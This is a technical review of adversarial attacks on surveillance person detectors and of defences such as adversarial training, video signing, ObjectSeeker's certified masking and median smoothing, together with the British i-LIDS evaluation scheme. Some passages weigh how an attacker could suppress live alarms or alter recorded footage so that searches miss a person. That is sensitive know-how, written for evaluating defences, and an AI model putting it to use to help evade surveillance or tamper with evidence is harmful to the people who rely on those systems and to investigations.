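Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, give the usual formula for adversarial training, in which θ stands for the network's internal values, D for the detector and L for its error on image x with correct boxes y:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(D_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part of adversarial training searches for the worst permitted change to each training image, often with projected gradient descent. The outer part adjusts the network to find the correct boxes despite that change. If each search takes ten rounds, a training step requires about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

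Winter and colleagues used a simpler version. They prepared attacked images in advance and continued training YOLOv3 on them. The table gives mean average precision in per cent:

| Further training on | Unaltered images | OSFD | Strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Three quarters OSFD, one quarter strong EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

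The mixture protected against both attacks nearly as well as specialised training did against each, but lowered the detector's score on ordinary images by 2.8 points. Adding unaltered images to the training set weakened the protection too much to be worthwhile. When only a quarter of the training images were altered with CAA, the detector scored 23 per cent against OSFD, compared with 53 per cent when all of them were.

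These gains may not hold against an attacker who has the retrained detector, because the test images appear to have come from attacks on the original one. The detector trained on OSFD scored slightly higher on images from a weak version of CAA (73.9) than on unaltered images (73.5), which would be odd if the attack had targeted that detector. With their adversarial clothes, Zhang and colleagues showed how much a new search against the defended detector can change the result.

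Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), all the adversarial training schemes for detectors did so. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on finding unusual events in video, describes the trade-off as intrinsic to the method. In Winter and colleagues' test, OSFD training slightly lowered the share of objects found and named correctly, from 83.8 to 82.2 per cent.

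Training a detector to withstand faint changes does not reliably protect it against printed patterns either. In *PBCAT* (2025), such training raised the FCOS detector's average precision against an all-over clothing texture from 0 to 30 per cent, but lowered it against a patch from 54 to 30 per cent.

Lébé and colleagues, some of whom work for the railway companies Alstom and SNCF, build the layers that produce the class scores so that a small change in the image can cause only a limited change in the scores. Combined with adversarial training, this improved results against unfamiliar attacks by up to 15 points. The method gives no proof for the final detections, because the part that positions the boxes has no such limit and the duplicate-removal step is hard to analyse.

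### Access, and why an attacker might not simply replace the video

A digital attacker must know the detector well enough to compute the change and then insert it into the video. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that the knowledge could come from an insider, theft, captured hardware or a published model. To insert the change, the attacker needs access only to the camera or its output, perhaps through maintenance work or a manipulated software update. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack on a well-protected military system unlikely but potentially severe. Neither their experiment nor those of Winter and Jayasundara included a break-in, so the success rates all apply to an attacker who already has access.

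What an attacker can achieve depends on where he gains access. Some cameras run the detector themselves, so changes made on the network would affect the recording but not the live alarm. If the detector runs on a central server, the same changes could suppress the alarm. An attacker with access only to the recorder can affect only later searches. An attacker on the network also has to decompress the video, alter it and compress it again, and the recompression may remove part of a faint perturbation.

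OSFD is also too slow for a live attack. It took 44 seconds per image on a graphics card, so one second of video at 25 frames per second would take about 18 minutes. A live attack would have to use something like the TNO overlay, which the attacker computes once and adds to every frame.

An attacker who can alter the video stream could also freeze the picture or replay footage of an empty yard. A replay deceives the guard as well as the software and requires no knowledge of the detector, whereas a faint perturbation leaves the burglar visible to anyone who looks at the screen. For a burglary in progress, this is a strong objection to treating such perturbations as a serious threat.

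But a replay has to match the weather, the light and everything else in view, and a guard may become suspicious when a colleague he has just sent outside never appears. A perturbed stream still shows the real scene, so it passes a quick check that the camera is working. This gives the perturbation an advantage where guards watch dozens of cameras and rely on alerts. However, Van Lier and colleagues think that trained operators might notice their overlay, and that its fine detail could make compressed files larger. The overlay also hides every object from the detector, and a detector that finds nobody in a busy street at noon would probably attract attention.

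An attacker has more time to alter recorded footage. Police may collect weeks of video and use a detector to pick out the moments when people appear. OSFD could alter the 100 frames of a four-second walk across a yard in about 75 minutes. The recording would still look plausible, without the gap that deleting the frames would leave, but the detector would fail to find the person. An investigator who watched the right minute would still see the person, but the detector would not flag that minute for review.

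Investigators can make this harder by searching the footage with a second detector of a different design. The OSFD images computed on YOLOv3 reduced the share of objects that DINO found and named correctly by only 12 per cent. An attacker who expected both detectors could try to compute a change that fools both. If someone with a motive had access to the recorder, police should not treat an empty search result as evidence that nobody was there.

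### What video authentication protects

Authentication can reveal such changes. A camera that supports it computes a short digital fingerprint of each segment of video and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the video still matches the fingerprint. Changing one pixel by a single level produces a different fingerprint, so the check detects even faint perturbations. If the camera also numbers or links the segments, the check also reveals missing ones.

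The signature can reveal only changes made after signing. An attacker who controls the camera's software may be able to alter the image before the camera signs it. If the system verifies signatures only when police export the footage, a perturbed stream can still suppress the alarm during the incident. Even routine conversion to another video format invalidates the signature, so investigators need the original file.

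Authenticating the video does not protect the detector itself. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that flipped 31 bits in a detector's stored values and made processing up to 20 times slower, without changing the images. A signature also does not protect against anything in front of the lens, because the camera would correctly sign video of a projected pattern or a man in a patterned shirt. In *SlowPerception*, another attack in their survey, a projector cast patterns into the scene that made a driving system detect phantom objects, with an average delay of 2.5 seconds.

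## ObjectSeeker: a mathematical guarantee against patches

A test of a defence covers only the attacks that somebody tried, so a few researchers have looked for proofs instead. A robustness certificate against patches proves that no patch within stated limits, however designed, can stop the detector from reporting a given person in a given image.

### DetectorGuard: a detection or an alert

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first general method for such proofs against patches that hide objects. It builds on a kind of image classifier for which proofs already existed, one that examines the image through many small windows and combines the results. If a patch is p pixels wide, each window is r pixels wide and neighbouring windows start s pixels apart, the patch can touch at most (p + r − 1)/s windows in each direction, rounded up. For example, with a patch of 32 pixels,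 windows of 33 pixels and a spacing of 8, the patch can touch at most 8 windows in each direction. That is 64 of the roughly 2,700 windows in an image of 416 by 416 pixels, and the attacker has no influence on the rest.

These classifiers are too inaccurate to replace a detector. According to Xiang and Mittal, the best of them lost more than 20 per cent in accuracy on a standard test. DetectorGuard therefore runs one alongside an ordinary detector and uses it only to map roughly where objects probably are. If every marked region coincides with one of the detector's boxes, DetectorGuard outputs the boxes. If a cluster of marked points has no box, it raises an attack alert. It keeps the detector's box when an object is missing from the map, so most of the classifier's mistakes do no harm.

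The windows' scores cannot fall below zero, so an attacker can at worst reduce every score he can reach to zero. To prove that a patch cannot hide a particular object, the program sets those scores to zero for each permitted patch position in turn. If enough of the map always remains to cause an alert, no patch of that size can hide the object.

DetectorGuard is guaranteed to either detect part of the object or raise an alert, but an alert gives neither a box nor a label. When other researchers later ran it with a newer detector, it raised false alerts on 5.2 per cent of unaltered images in VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. At that rate, a camera recording 25 frames per second would trigger more than one false alert every second. Against patches placed on the object, the guarantee covered only 12 per cent of the objects in VOC and 3 per cent in COCO, a harder collection.

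### Masking a patch without knowing where it is

Those later figures come from Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, who dropped the special classifier. If a defender knew that the patch measured 32 by 32 pixels, he could cover every possible square of that size in turn, and one of the covers would hide the whole patch. In practice he does not know its size, shape or position. ObjectSeeker therefore blacks out much larger parts of the image:

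1. The program places 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at equal distances across the image. For each line, it makes one copy with everything on one side blacked out and another with everything on the other side blacked out, which gives 120 masked images.
2. It runs an ordinary, unmodified detector on the original image and on all the masked ones.
3. It deletes a box found in a masked image if more than 60 per cent of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
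4. It groups the remaining boxes that largely overlap and replaces each group with one box covering all of it. The output consists of these boxes and those from the original image.

Without an attack, the detector finds a man in the original image and in many of the masked ones, and step 3 removes the duplicate boxes. If a patch hides him from the detector in the original image, that image has no box for him, so step 3 keeps the boxes from masked images where the mask covers the patch but leaves him visible. The program then reports him.

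### Why one good box is enough

Once a mask covers the whole patch, the masked image is the same whatever the patch looks like. A tester can therefore take a photograph without a patch, black out the same area and run the detector. The result will be the same for every attack in that position, including attacks not yet invented.

However, the attacker still controls the original image and every masked image in which part of the patch is visible. He could try to create a false box that makes step 3 delete the good one. The proof has to exclude this. Let g be the true box around the man, m the good box from a masked image, and T the share of the man that the final box must cover. The good box is safe if

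(0.6 × area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g > T.

A false box can delete m only if it covers more than 60 per cent of it. The part of m outside the man is too small to account for all of this overlap, so the false box must also cover part of the man. It then counts as a detection of him and remains in the output. Step 4 cannot undo this because merging only enlarges boxes.

To certify a person, the program checks every permitted patch position. Each position must have at least one mask that covers the patch completely and leaves an image in which the detector finds a safe box.

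### An example with one man and twelve masks

Suppose an image is 400 pixels wide and 400 high, with only three lines in each direction, at 100, 200 and 300 pixels. This gives 12 masks. A man's box extends from 140 to 240 pixels across and from 60 to 360 pixels down, so its area is 30,000 pixels. The patch is 40 by 40 pixels, or 1 per cent of the image. Assume that the detector recognises a person whenever at least a third of him is visible, and that T is zero.

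| Patch position | Best mask that covers it | Visible part of the man | Value of the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right corner | Everything right of 300 | All of him | 0.60 | Safe |
| Shins, 310 to 350 down | Everything below 300 | Upper 80% | 0.48 | Safe |
| Stomach, 180 to 220 down | Everything above 300 | Lower 20% | No box | Fails |

The patch on the man's stomach crosses both the vertical and horizontal middle lines, so no mask based on those lines covers all of it. The other masks that cover it leave only his head, only his lower legs, or none of him visible. The detector finds nobody in any of these masked images, so the certificate fails.

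With 30 lines in each direction, one line would run about 11 pixels above this patch. Blacking out everything below that line would leave roughly the top third of the man, just enough for the assumed detector, so the position would pass. More lines therefore help, although Xiang and colleagues found little benefit beyond 30. A failed certificate means only that this method cannot rule out a successful patch.

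### How many objects the proof covers

Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects for which the program can complete the proof. Xiang and colleagues measured it on VOC, COCO and KITTI (street images taken from a car) with two detectors, YOLOR and one based on a network called Swin. The table gives the results in per cent for one square patch that fills 1 per cent of the image. "Far" means that the patch is more than about a tenth of the image away from the object, "over" means that it overlaps the object's box, and "close" covers everything in between.

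| Method and detector | Images | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | VOC | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | COCO | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | KITTI | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | KITTI | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
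| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | KITTI | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The ObjectSeeker figures also include a guarantee of the object's label, which DetectorGuard cannot provide. This matters for person detection because one of the 2019 patterns made YOLOv2 label people as teddy bears.

The "far" column matters for surveillance because a detector uses an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. Xiang and Mittal cite an experiment in which a printed patch hid objects some distance away from it. An intruder could exploit this by hanging a poster on a wall and walking past it. A pattern on a shirt belongs in the "over" column, where the proof covers between 10 and 23 per cent of objects and provides no guarantee for the rest.

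None of these figures is for people alone. VOC has 20 classes of object and COCO has 80, while the researchers' version of KITTI combines cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The published results don't show whether the guarantee works better or worse for people than on average. It might work better because training data contains many people, or worse because people are narrow and a patch can cover much of their width.

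Object size explains part of the weakness. In COCO, 47 per cent of objects fill less than 1 per cent of the image, so a patch covering 1 per cent could hide them entirely. In VOC the share is 10 per cent. Xiang and colleagues found that larger objects were easier to certify. Enlarging the patch from 1 to 10 per cent of the image gradually lowered certified recall for patches on the object but hardly affected the other two columns. The patch's shape made little difference. The "over" figure for VOC stayed between 17 and 21 per cent for rectangles ranging from 16 times as wide as high to 16 times as high as wide.

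A patch's share of the image also depends on its distance from the camera. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square covering 1 per cent measures 144 pixels on each side. If a man 1.8 metres tall appears 300 pixels high, this corresponds to a board 86 centimetres wide, more than twice as wide as the 40-centimetre board of 2019. The smaller board reaches 1 per cent of the frame only when the man appears about 650 pixels high. The limit therefore allows a larger board when the man is farther from the camera.

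### A weak definition of detection

With YOLOR on KITTI, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3 per cent of objects against distant patches, at a setting where the detector found only 80 per cent of objects in ordinary use. The certified figure can be higher because it uses a looser test of overlap. Ordinary recall requires an intersection over union above 0.5. The certificate uses intersection over area, the share of the true box that the reported box covers, and in the main results any share above zero is enough.

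A box that touches only the man's hat would therefore count, and so would a box around the entire image, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. ObjectSeeker does not exploit this by always drawing huge boxes, because that would ruin its results on ordinary images, where the researchers used the usual measure. But the proof guarantees very little about the box's location under attack.

When Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall on VOC over values of T from any overlap to nearly the whole object, the YOLOR figures fell from 58.9 to 34.5 per cent for distant patches and from 18.0 to 4.35 per cent for patches on the object. Part of this fall comes from the method's formula, which can never exceed 0.6, even when the good box fits perfectly, so the proof cannot guarantee coverage of more than 60 per cent of an object.

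ObjectSeeker also has a version that certifies an intersection over union above 0.5. It covered 48 per cent of objects in VOC and 38 per cent in COCO with YOLOR, but only against distant patches. The paper describes the same guarantee for closer patches as significantly harder to achieve.

Whether the weak measure is good enough depends on the task. Police who want to know whether anybody appears in a recording need only a box that leads them to the right frame. An alarm for a marked area also needs to know where the person is standing. In the example above, the mask that covers the shins produces a box that ends 60 pixels above the man's feet. If the software takes the bottom edge of the box as his position, it will place him too far from the camera. This may place him outside the area, in which case the alarm will not sound despite the certified detection.

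### The price in accuracy and computing time

ObjectSeeker reduces accuracy on unaltered images only slightly. With YOLOR, average precision fell from 94.3 to 92.9 per cent on VOC, from 70.3 to 69.3 on COCO and from 93.2 to 92.9 on KITTI.

Computing time is the larger drawback, because the standard version runs the detector 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced this by using 10 lines in each direction instead of 30. At an image size of 1,280 pixels, processing each image still took 771 milliseconds on one graphics card and 117 on eight. Halving the image size cut the eight-card time to 40 milliseconds, just fast enough for 25 frames per second. This lowered certified recall only from 58.8 to 58.4 per cent, but halving the size again reduced it to 41.2 per cent.

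Few operators would buy eight graphics cards for every camera. The researchers suggest checking only some of the frames, or using the method on recorded video. At 771 milliseconds per frame, one card would need about 19 hours to search an hour of footage at 25 frames per second, or about 46 minutes if it checked one frame per second. This makes ObjectSeeker more practical for an investigation than for a live alarm. An operator with little computing power might do better with DetectorGuard, which only doubles the detector's running time. It certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when both were limited to less than 20 times the normal computing time.

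### Median smoothing against faint digital changes

ObjectSeeker cannot help against a perturbation spread over the whole image, because every mask leaves some of it visible. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) provides a certificate for this case. It covers changes up to a set total size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. The paper's examples use a limit of 0.36.

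This is a very small budget. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker could change about 8,400 of the 519,168 values in a 416 by 416 pixel image by one brightness level each. Changing every value by 8 levels, the common budget of 8/255, would give a perturbation of about 22.6, more than 60 times the limit. The certificate therefore doesn't cover most of the digital attacks that researchers test.

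The method adds random noise to the image, removes most of it with a denoising program and runs the detector. It repeats this many times with fresh noise. Lébé and colleagues report 2,000 runs for one result. For each edge of the man's box, the method then sorts the 2,000 positions and reports the median.

Chiang and colleagues chose the median because a few outliers can shift an average far. If the detector puts the left edge near pixel 140 in most runs but at pixel 600 in some, the average may lie where no run placed it, while the median stays near 140. The guarantee for an average is also too loose to be useful for boxes, because it depends on the full range of possible positions.

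A slightly altered image, once covered in random noise, looks much like the original covered in random noise. An attack within the budget can therefore change how often each result occurs only by a limited amount. If ε is the budget, σ the strength of the noise and Φ(z) the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, the median under attack must stay between these two percentiles of the results without an attack:

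Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

If the noise strength equals the budget, so that ε/σ is 1, the percentiles are about 16 and 84. If the left edge is at pixel 134 at the 16th percentile and at pixel 146 at the 84th, no attack within the budget can move the reported edge outside that range. Stronger noise brings the percentiles closer together but also scatters the detector's results more, so the range in pixels may grow.

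Once each of the four edges has an upper and a lower bound, there are 16 extreme boxes. The program calculates the intersection over union of each one with the true box and keeps the lowest value. For a man's box of 60 by 160 pixels whose edges can each move by 6 pixels, the lowest value is 0.74, which occurs when the box shrinks on all sides. This exceeds 0.5, so the detection counts as certified by the usual standard. This guarantee is stronger than ObjectSeeker's. The label is a fifth number, and the program certifies it only if its two bounds are equal.

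The detector may report three people in one noisy copy and four in the next, in a different order, which makes it hard to match each person across copies. To do this, Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position and group them by label or by region of the image. They treat a missing box as infinitely far away, so if the detector misses the man in too many noisy copies, a bound becomes infinite and there is no certificate.

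At 5 milliseconds per run, 2,000 runs would take 10 seconds for a single frame. In its final assessment of *Detection as Regression* (2020), NeurIPS assumed that the researchers would add a discussion of speed and an evaluation on the full test set. The 2,000 runs are also only a sample of all possible noise, so the program widens the bounds a little. Its certificate holds with high confidence rather than complete certainty, whereas ObjectSeeker's proof involves no chance.

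### What the guarantee means for a real camera

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes conventional certification as pointwise, meaning that each certified image has its own local guarantee. ObjectSeeker's certificate is narrower still, because it covers only one object in one image. Computing it requires an image without a patch and a box that somebody has already drawn by hand around the object.

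Police therefore cannot attach a certificate to a new frame from a street camera. ObjectSeeker's four steps require no labels, so police could still run them on the frame, and would probably detect some people an ordinary detector would miss. But if ObjectSeeker found nobody, they could not tell whether the street was empty or contained somebody the proof would not have covered. They could not infer the probability from the certified recall of 18 per cent on VOC either, because their street differs from the photographs in VOC.

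An operator could get more useful evidence by filming volunteers without patches at his own site, labelling the footage and calculating certified recall for it. The result might be better for a whole walk than for single images. If a volunteer crosses a yard in 100 frames and the proof covers him in only 18, no permitted patch could have prevented detection in those 18. An alarm that needed any five detections, regardless of where the boxes were, would therefore have sounded. Xiang and colleagues did not measure this because they tested separate photographs. The covered frames might also all fall in the last second, when he is close to the camera.

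Even then, the certificate assumes that everything outside the patch stays the same. A man carrying a board holds his arms differently and casts a different shadow, so the image also changes outside the patch. In another respect, the proof is stricter than it needs to be, because it covers patches of any colour, including colours that no printer can produce.

The main threat model does not cover two patches, such as a print on a shirt and another on a bag. Xiang and colleagues tested this case on 200 VOC images, using two patches of 0.5 per cent each and combining masks in pairs. Certified recall was 51.7 per cent for patches far from the object, 24.6 per cent for patches close to it and 5.1 per cent for patches on it. There were too many pairs of positions to check, so the program tried only one in 2,500. These figures are therefore weaker than certificates, because an attack at an untested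 pair of positions might still succeed.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee cannot cover patterned shirts and trousers, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, because a mask that removes the whole pattern also removes most of the wearer.

The proof also covers only missed objects. ObjectSeeker reports any box from a masked image that step 3 does not delete, so even without an attack, a coat stand that looks like a person when half the room is black can cause a false alarm. To limit this, Xiang and colleagues accepted these boxes only at high confidence, at least 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC. A lower threshold would raise certified recall but reduce precision. Their test images mostly contain objects, so the small loss in average precision does not show how many false alarms the detector would raise in a yard that is empty all night. The defence may even help an attacker who wants the detector to report a person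 who is not there, because he can succeed in any of 121 images instead of one. The researchers suggest checking the reported boxes with a separate classifier, but this check would have no proof.

*Position* (2025) claims in its full title that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and the claim fits person detectors well. A regulator could use certified recall to compare two detectors on the same footage, but not as evidence that either is secure.

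### Progress since 2022

ObjectSeeker's figures still seem to be the best for patches that hide objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) presents the method with its original results, and in July 2026 Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage.

Lébé and colleagues review two proofs from 2025, both covering small changes to the image rather than patches. VerifIoU calculates the lowest intersection over union that such changes can cause, but only for detectors that look for a single object. The other work certified a modified YOLOv2 that finds airport runways in image sections of 128 by 128 pixels, less than 1 per cent of the pixels in a full high-definition frame. They conclude that neither approach yet works for large detectors and datasets.

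Research on image classifiers has moved faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the repeated sampling with a calculation, making certification nearly ten times faster. A similar speedup for median smoothing would cut the time per frame from 10 seconds to about one, which is still too slow for live video. Nobody has shown that the calculation works for bounding boxes.

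Work on patches also continues. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for "certified detection". The term can mislead, because it refers to a guarantee of detecting harmful patches, not people. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, when images may already contain a patch. A police force with a new recording is in this situation, and a comparable certificate for person detectors would be more useful to it than a higher score on VOC.

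ObjectSeeker could improve without new mathematics, because it works with any detector. Its performance depends on how well the detector recognises people when half the image is black. Swin did better than YOLOR on VOC and worse on COCO, although the two had nearly the same average precision on both, so average precision is a poor guide to this ability. Training a detector on partly hidden people would probably raise certified recall.

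## i-LIDS: the British government's test for intruder detection

A security manager choosing an alarm system wants to know how often it will miss an intruder, but a proof about single images does not establish that rate. In 2006, the British government launched the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS), a collection of surveillance footage for testing commercial products. The Centre for Applied Science and Technology (CAST), a Home Office laboratory, ran it in partnership with the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). Products that scored well enough entered a catalogue of approved equipment for government buyers and operators of critical infrastructure.

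The library covered six scenarios, including abandoned bags on an underground platform and illegally parked cars. The one closest to person detection was the "sterile zone", a strip of ground between two security fences. The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) defined the alarm event as the presence of a person in the marked zone. Nobody was supposed to be there, so the system did not have to identify the person or interpret their behaviour.

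### Public footage and a secret set

CAST divided the footage for each scenario into three equivalent sets. Each set for the sterile zone lasted about 24 hours. Manufacturers and academics could buy a training set for developing their software and a test set for measuring its performance. CAST kept the third, the evaluation set, to itself. Some sequences showed actors staging intrusions, and others showed only ordinary activity. The footage included night, rain, snow and fog, along with likely causes of false alarms such as foxes, rabbits, insects on the camera and shadows falling through the fence.

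A manufacturer with the evaluation footage could adjust its software until it passed. It might set the detection threshold just below the score of a crawling man in one clip and just above the score of a fox in another. The software would then be perfect on those clips but perhaps no better on any others. Picking the best of 1,000 camouflage patterns on a few images inflates that pattern's success rate in the same way.

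To apply, manufacturers had to report their system's score on the whole test set, and they were not allowed to use any of that set for configuration. CAST then invited selected manufacturers to lend it their systems, played the secret tapes in random order, and erased any stored footage before returning the equipment.

The evaluation footage was secret, but the Home Office asked manufacturers to optimise their systems for each camera view in the scenario, and the sterile zone had only two. The evaluation therefore tested how a system handled new events in familiar surroundings. Installers also adjust a system to its site, but they don't usually have 48 hours of footage that includes staged intrusions. After each evaluation, CAST also told manufacturers about their systems' deficiencies. A manufacturer who came back with an improved version had therefore learned something about the secret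 footage, so a set that never changed would gradually have lost its value as a test.

### Ten seconds to raise an alarm

The system under test received the video as if from a live camera and signalled each alarm by switching a relay. It had ten seconds to respond once an intrusion began. Several alarms within those ten seconds counted as one detection, and any alarm after them counted as false. A system that responded after 11 seconds was therefore penalised twice, for a miss and a false alarm.

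Ten seconds of this footage contain 250 frames, and detecting the intruder in a few of them might be enough to raise an alarm. The per-frame miss rates in the clothing experiments are therefore not comparable with i-LIDS results.

The relay also gave no location. If a rabbit set off the alarm five seconds after a man entered the zone, CAST would have counted the man as detected. This hardly matters for a system with few false alarms, but one that raised a false alarm every minute on average, at random times, would "detect" about 15 per cent of intruders by chance.

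### How the score weighs misses against false alarms

CAST combined recall r and precision p into one score:

F1 = (α + 1)rp / (r + αp)

The weight α sets the importance of recall. If α is 1, both count equally, and as α grows, the score approaches recall alone. The meaning of α is easier to see when the formula uses a for correct alarms, b for false alarms and c for misses:

F1 = (α + 1)a / [(α + 1)a + b + αc]

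Each miss adds α to the denominator and each false alarm adds 1, so a miss counts α times as much as a false alarm.

Manufacturers could enter a system for two roles. In the alert role, the system alerted a guard to an intrusion as it happened, and in the recording role, it triggered a recording for later review. For the sterile zone, the Home Office set α at 0.65 for alerts and 75 for recording, so a miss counted about two thirds as much as a false alarm in the alert role and 75 times as much in the recording role.

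Suppose that a hypothetical system faces 200 intrusions in 24 hours of footage, and that its manufacturer can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Alert score | Recording score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 10 | 60 | 95% | 76% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| High | 170 | 30 | 10 | 85% | 94% | 0.90 | 0.85 |

For the low threshold, the alert score is 1.65 × 0.95 × 0.76 / (0.95 + 0.65 × 0.76) = 0.83. The manufacturer would submit the system with the high threshold for alerts and the low one for recording. CAST published the weights so that manufacturers could make this choice.

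Although the test was for systems guarding critical infrastructure, it penalised a false alarm more than a missed intruder. The likely reason is that guards who receive too many false alarms stop checking them, and the Home Office had started i-LIDS partly to relieve overloaded camera operators. It still gave misses more weight in this test than in the other alert tests for which it published a value of α, such as abandoned bags, where α was only 0.35.

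A system needed a score of 0.7 on the public test set to enter the evaluation. In the alert role, a system with no false alarms could score 0.7 while missing 52 per cent of intruders. In the recording role, a system that detected every intruder could do so even if only 3 per cent of its alarms were genuine. The Home Office warned that the standard for approval was considerably stricter, but did not publish the pass marks.

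A buyer therefore knew that an approved product had exceeded some score, but not which errors it made. In the example, the high threshold scores 0.90 with 30 missed intruders. A system that missed nobody but raised 35 false alarms would score the same. A court could not derive a miss rate from the approval.

The score also depends on how many intrusions the actors staged, since precision falls when intruders are rare. At a real fence with one intrusion a year, the high threshold's ten false alarms a day would reduce precision from 94 per cent to less than 0.03 per cent. F1 is a fair way to rank products on the same footage, but a site manager would learn more from recall and the number of false alarms per day.

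### What a test without misses can show

A system might find every intruder in the secret footage and still miss some later. If its true miss rate is q and the events are independent, the chance that it misses nobody in n events is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

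This bound is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 100 events and no misses, the bound is 2.95 per cent. With 3,000 events, it is 0.1 per cent, so showing that a system misses fewer than one intruder in 1,000 takes about 3,000 intrusions without a miss.

The Home Office did not state how many intrusions the secret set contained. To fit 3,000 into 24 hours, an actor would have to enter the zone every 29 seconds, leaving little of the quiet footage needed to test for false alarms. One hundred intrusions would mean one about every 14 minutes. A set of this length could therefore support a claim that a detector misses at most a few per cent of intrusions, but could hardly support a claim of a tenth of a per cent.

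If the system does miss somebody, the bound is higher. Ten misses in 200 events give an observed miss rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 8 per cent.

A similar calculation works for false alarms, using hours of footage instead of events. A detector that raises no false alarms in 24 hours could still average three a day. Ruling out an average of one a week requires at least three weeks of footage without a false alarm.

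### When the bound no longer holds

The calculation assumes that the intrusions are independent. Suppose that 100 intrusions came from ten filming sessions, each with one actor in the same clothes under the same light. If the system always detected either all ten crossings in a session or none, the test would contain only ten independent events, and the bound would be 26 per cent instead of 2.95 per cent. Real footage would lie somewhere between this case and full independence. To find out where, a tester would have to compare results between actors, nights and camera positions, because the number of crossings isn't enough to tell.

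The bound also applies only to the operating conditions from which the events came. At another site, the camera may be mounted higher, the lamps may cause glare, or the grass may be long enough to hide a crawling man. More footage from the two i-LIDS views would narrow the bound for those views but provide no information about the other site.

The bound describes an average over all the intrusions in a test, so it may not hold for an intruder who chooses how and when to enter. Suppose that a system detects all 3,000 intrusions in a test, but only ten of them involve rolling through fog. The bound on the miss rate is 0.1 per cent for all intrusions together, but 26 per cent for rolling through fog. An intruder who knew this would wait for fog and then roll through it. If nobody in the footage wears adversarial clothing, the test sets no limit on how often such clothing would work. Proofs such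 as ObjectSeeker's avoid this problem for small patches by covering every possible pattern, though only for particular people in particular images.

### Compressed video and cameras with built-in software

CAST's evaluations used uncompressed video, while most real systems compress it to save storage and network capacity. Mahendrarajah (2011), in *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*, used compressed sterile-zone clips to test a system that had earned the highest i-LIDS classification. The system took longer to raise an alarm as compression increased, and its detection performance did not decline in proportion to the compression.

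The ten-second limit might explain part of this. If compression delays an alarm from five seconds to eight, the score stays the same, but an alarm delayed to 11 seconds counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Mahendrarajah described the results as preliminary, and they concern one product. Still, they show that a routine change, such as a new recorder setting, can take an approved system outside the conditions of its test.

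Around 2013, Frank Crouwel, managing director of the security company NW Systems, complained in a trade magazine that i-LIDS was becoming outdated. He thought the tests suited traditional CCTV and software running on a separate computer, while manufacturers were moving to network cameras with built-in video analysis. He still considered i-LIDS the only globally recognised scheme of its kind and wrote that approval helped companies win large contracts in Asia and the Middle East.

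The test procedure supports his criticism. CAST supplied the footage through a cable as an analogue television signal, with 576 lines per picture. A camera that analyses its own images has no input for such a signal, so CAST could have tested one only by modifying it or pointing it at a screen. A modern camera with 1,080 lines also records detail that the i-LIDS footage lacked, including the detail of a printed pattern.

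### Evasive movement, but no recorded disguise

The actors tried to avoid detection. The index to the sterile-zone footage has nine categories of movement: walking, running, walking with a ladder, creeping, crouching at a walk, crouching at a run, crawling, dragging the body along the ground and rolling sideways. It also records whether one or two people approached and whether they moved straight or diagonally towards the fence. This makes i-LIDS more demanding than a test in which people only walk past the camera. Someone rolling along the ground looks little like the upright pedestrians in the INRIA images.

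The index has no category for clothing or disguise in the sterile zone. The Home Office did record whether the owner of an abandoned bag was smartly or casually dressed, and any distinctive colour in the scenario for tracking people between cameras. A later set of infrared and thermal footage includes a "wet suit run". A wetsuit holds back body heat, as Zhu and colleagues' insulated coat does, but this category probably represents a swimmer coming ashore. Some actors in the sterile zone may have worn dark clothes, but there is no sign that the test was designed to measure the effect of camouflage.

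The original design could not have included adversarial patterns, since the guide appeared eight years before the printed board of 2019. The software tested was probably also different. Each sequence with staged intrusions began with at least three minutes of footage to let learning systems adapt to the scene, which suggests that some of them learned what the empty zone looked like and then reacted to changes. A patterned shirt would not hide anyone from such a system, because the system would react to the shirt as a change.

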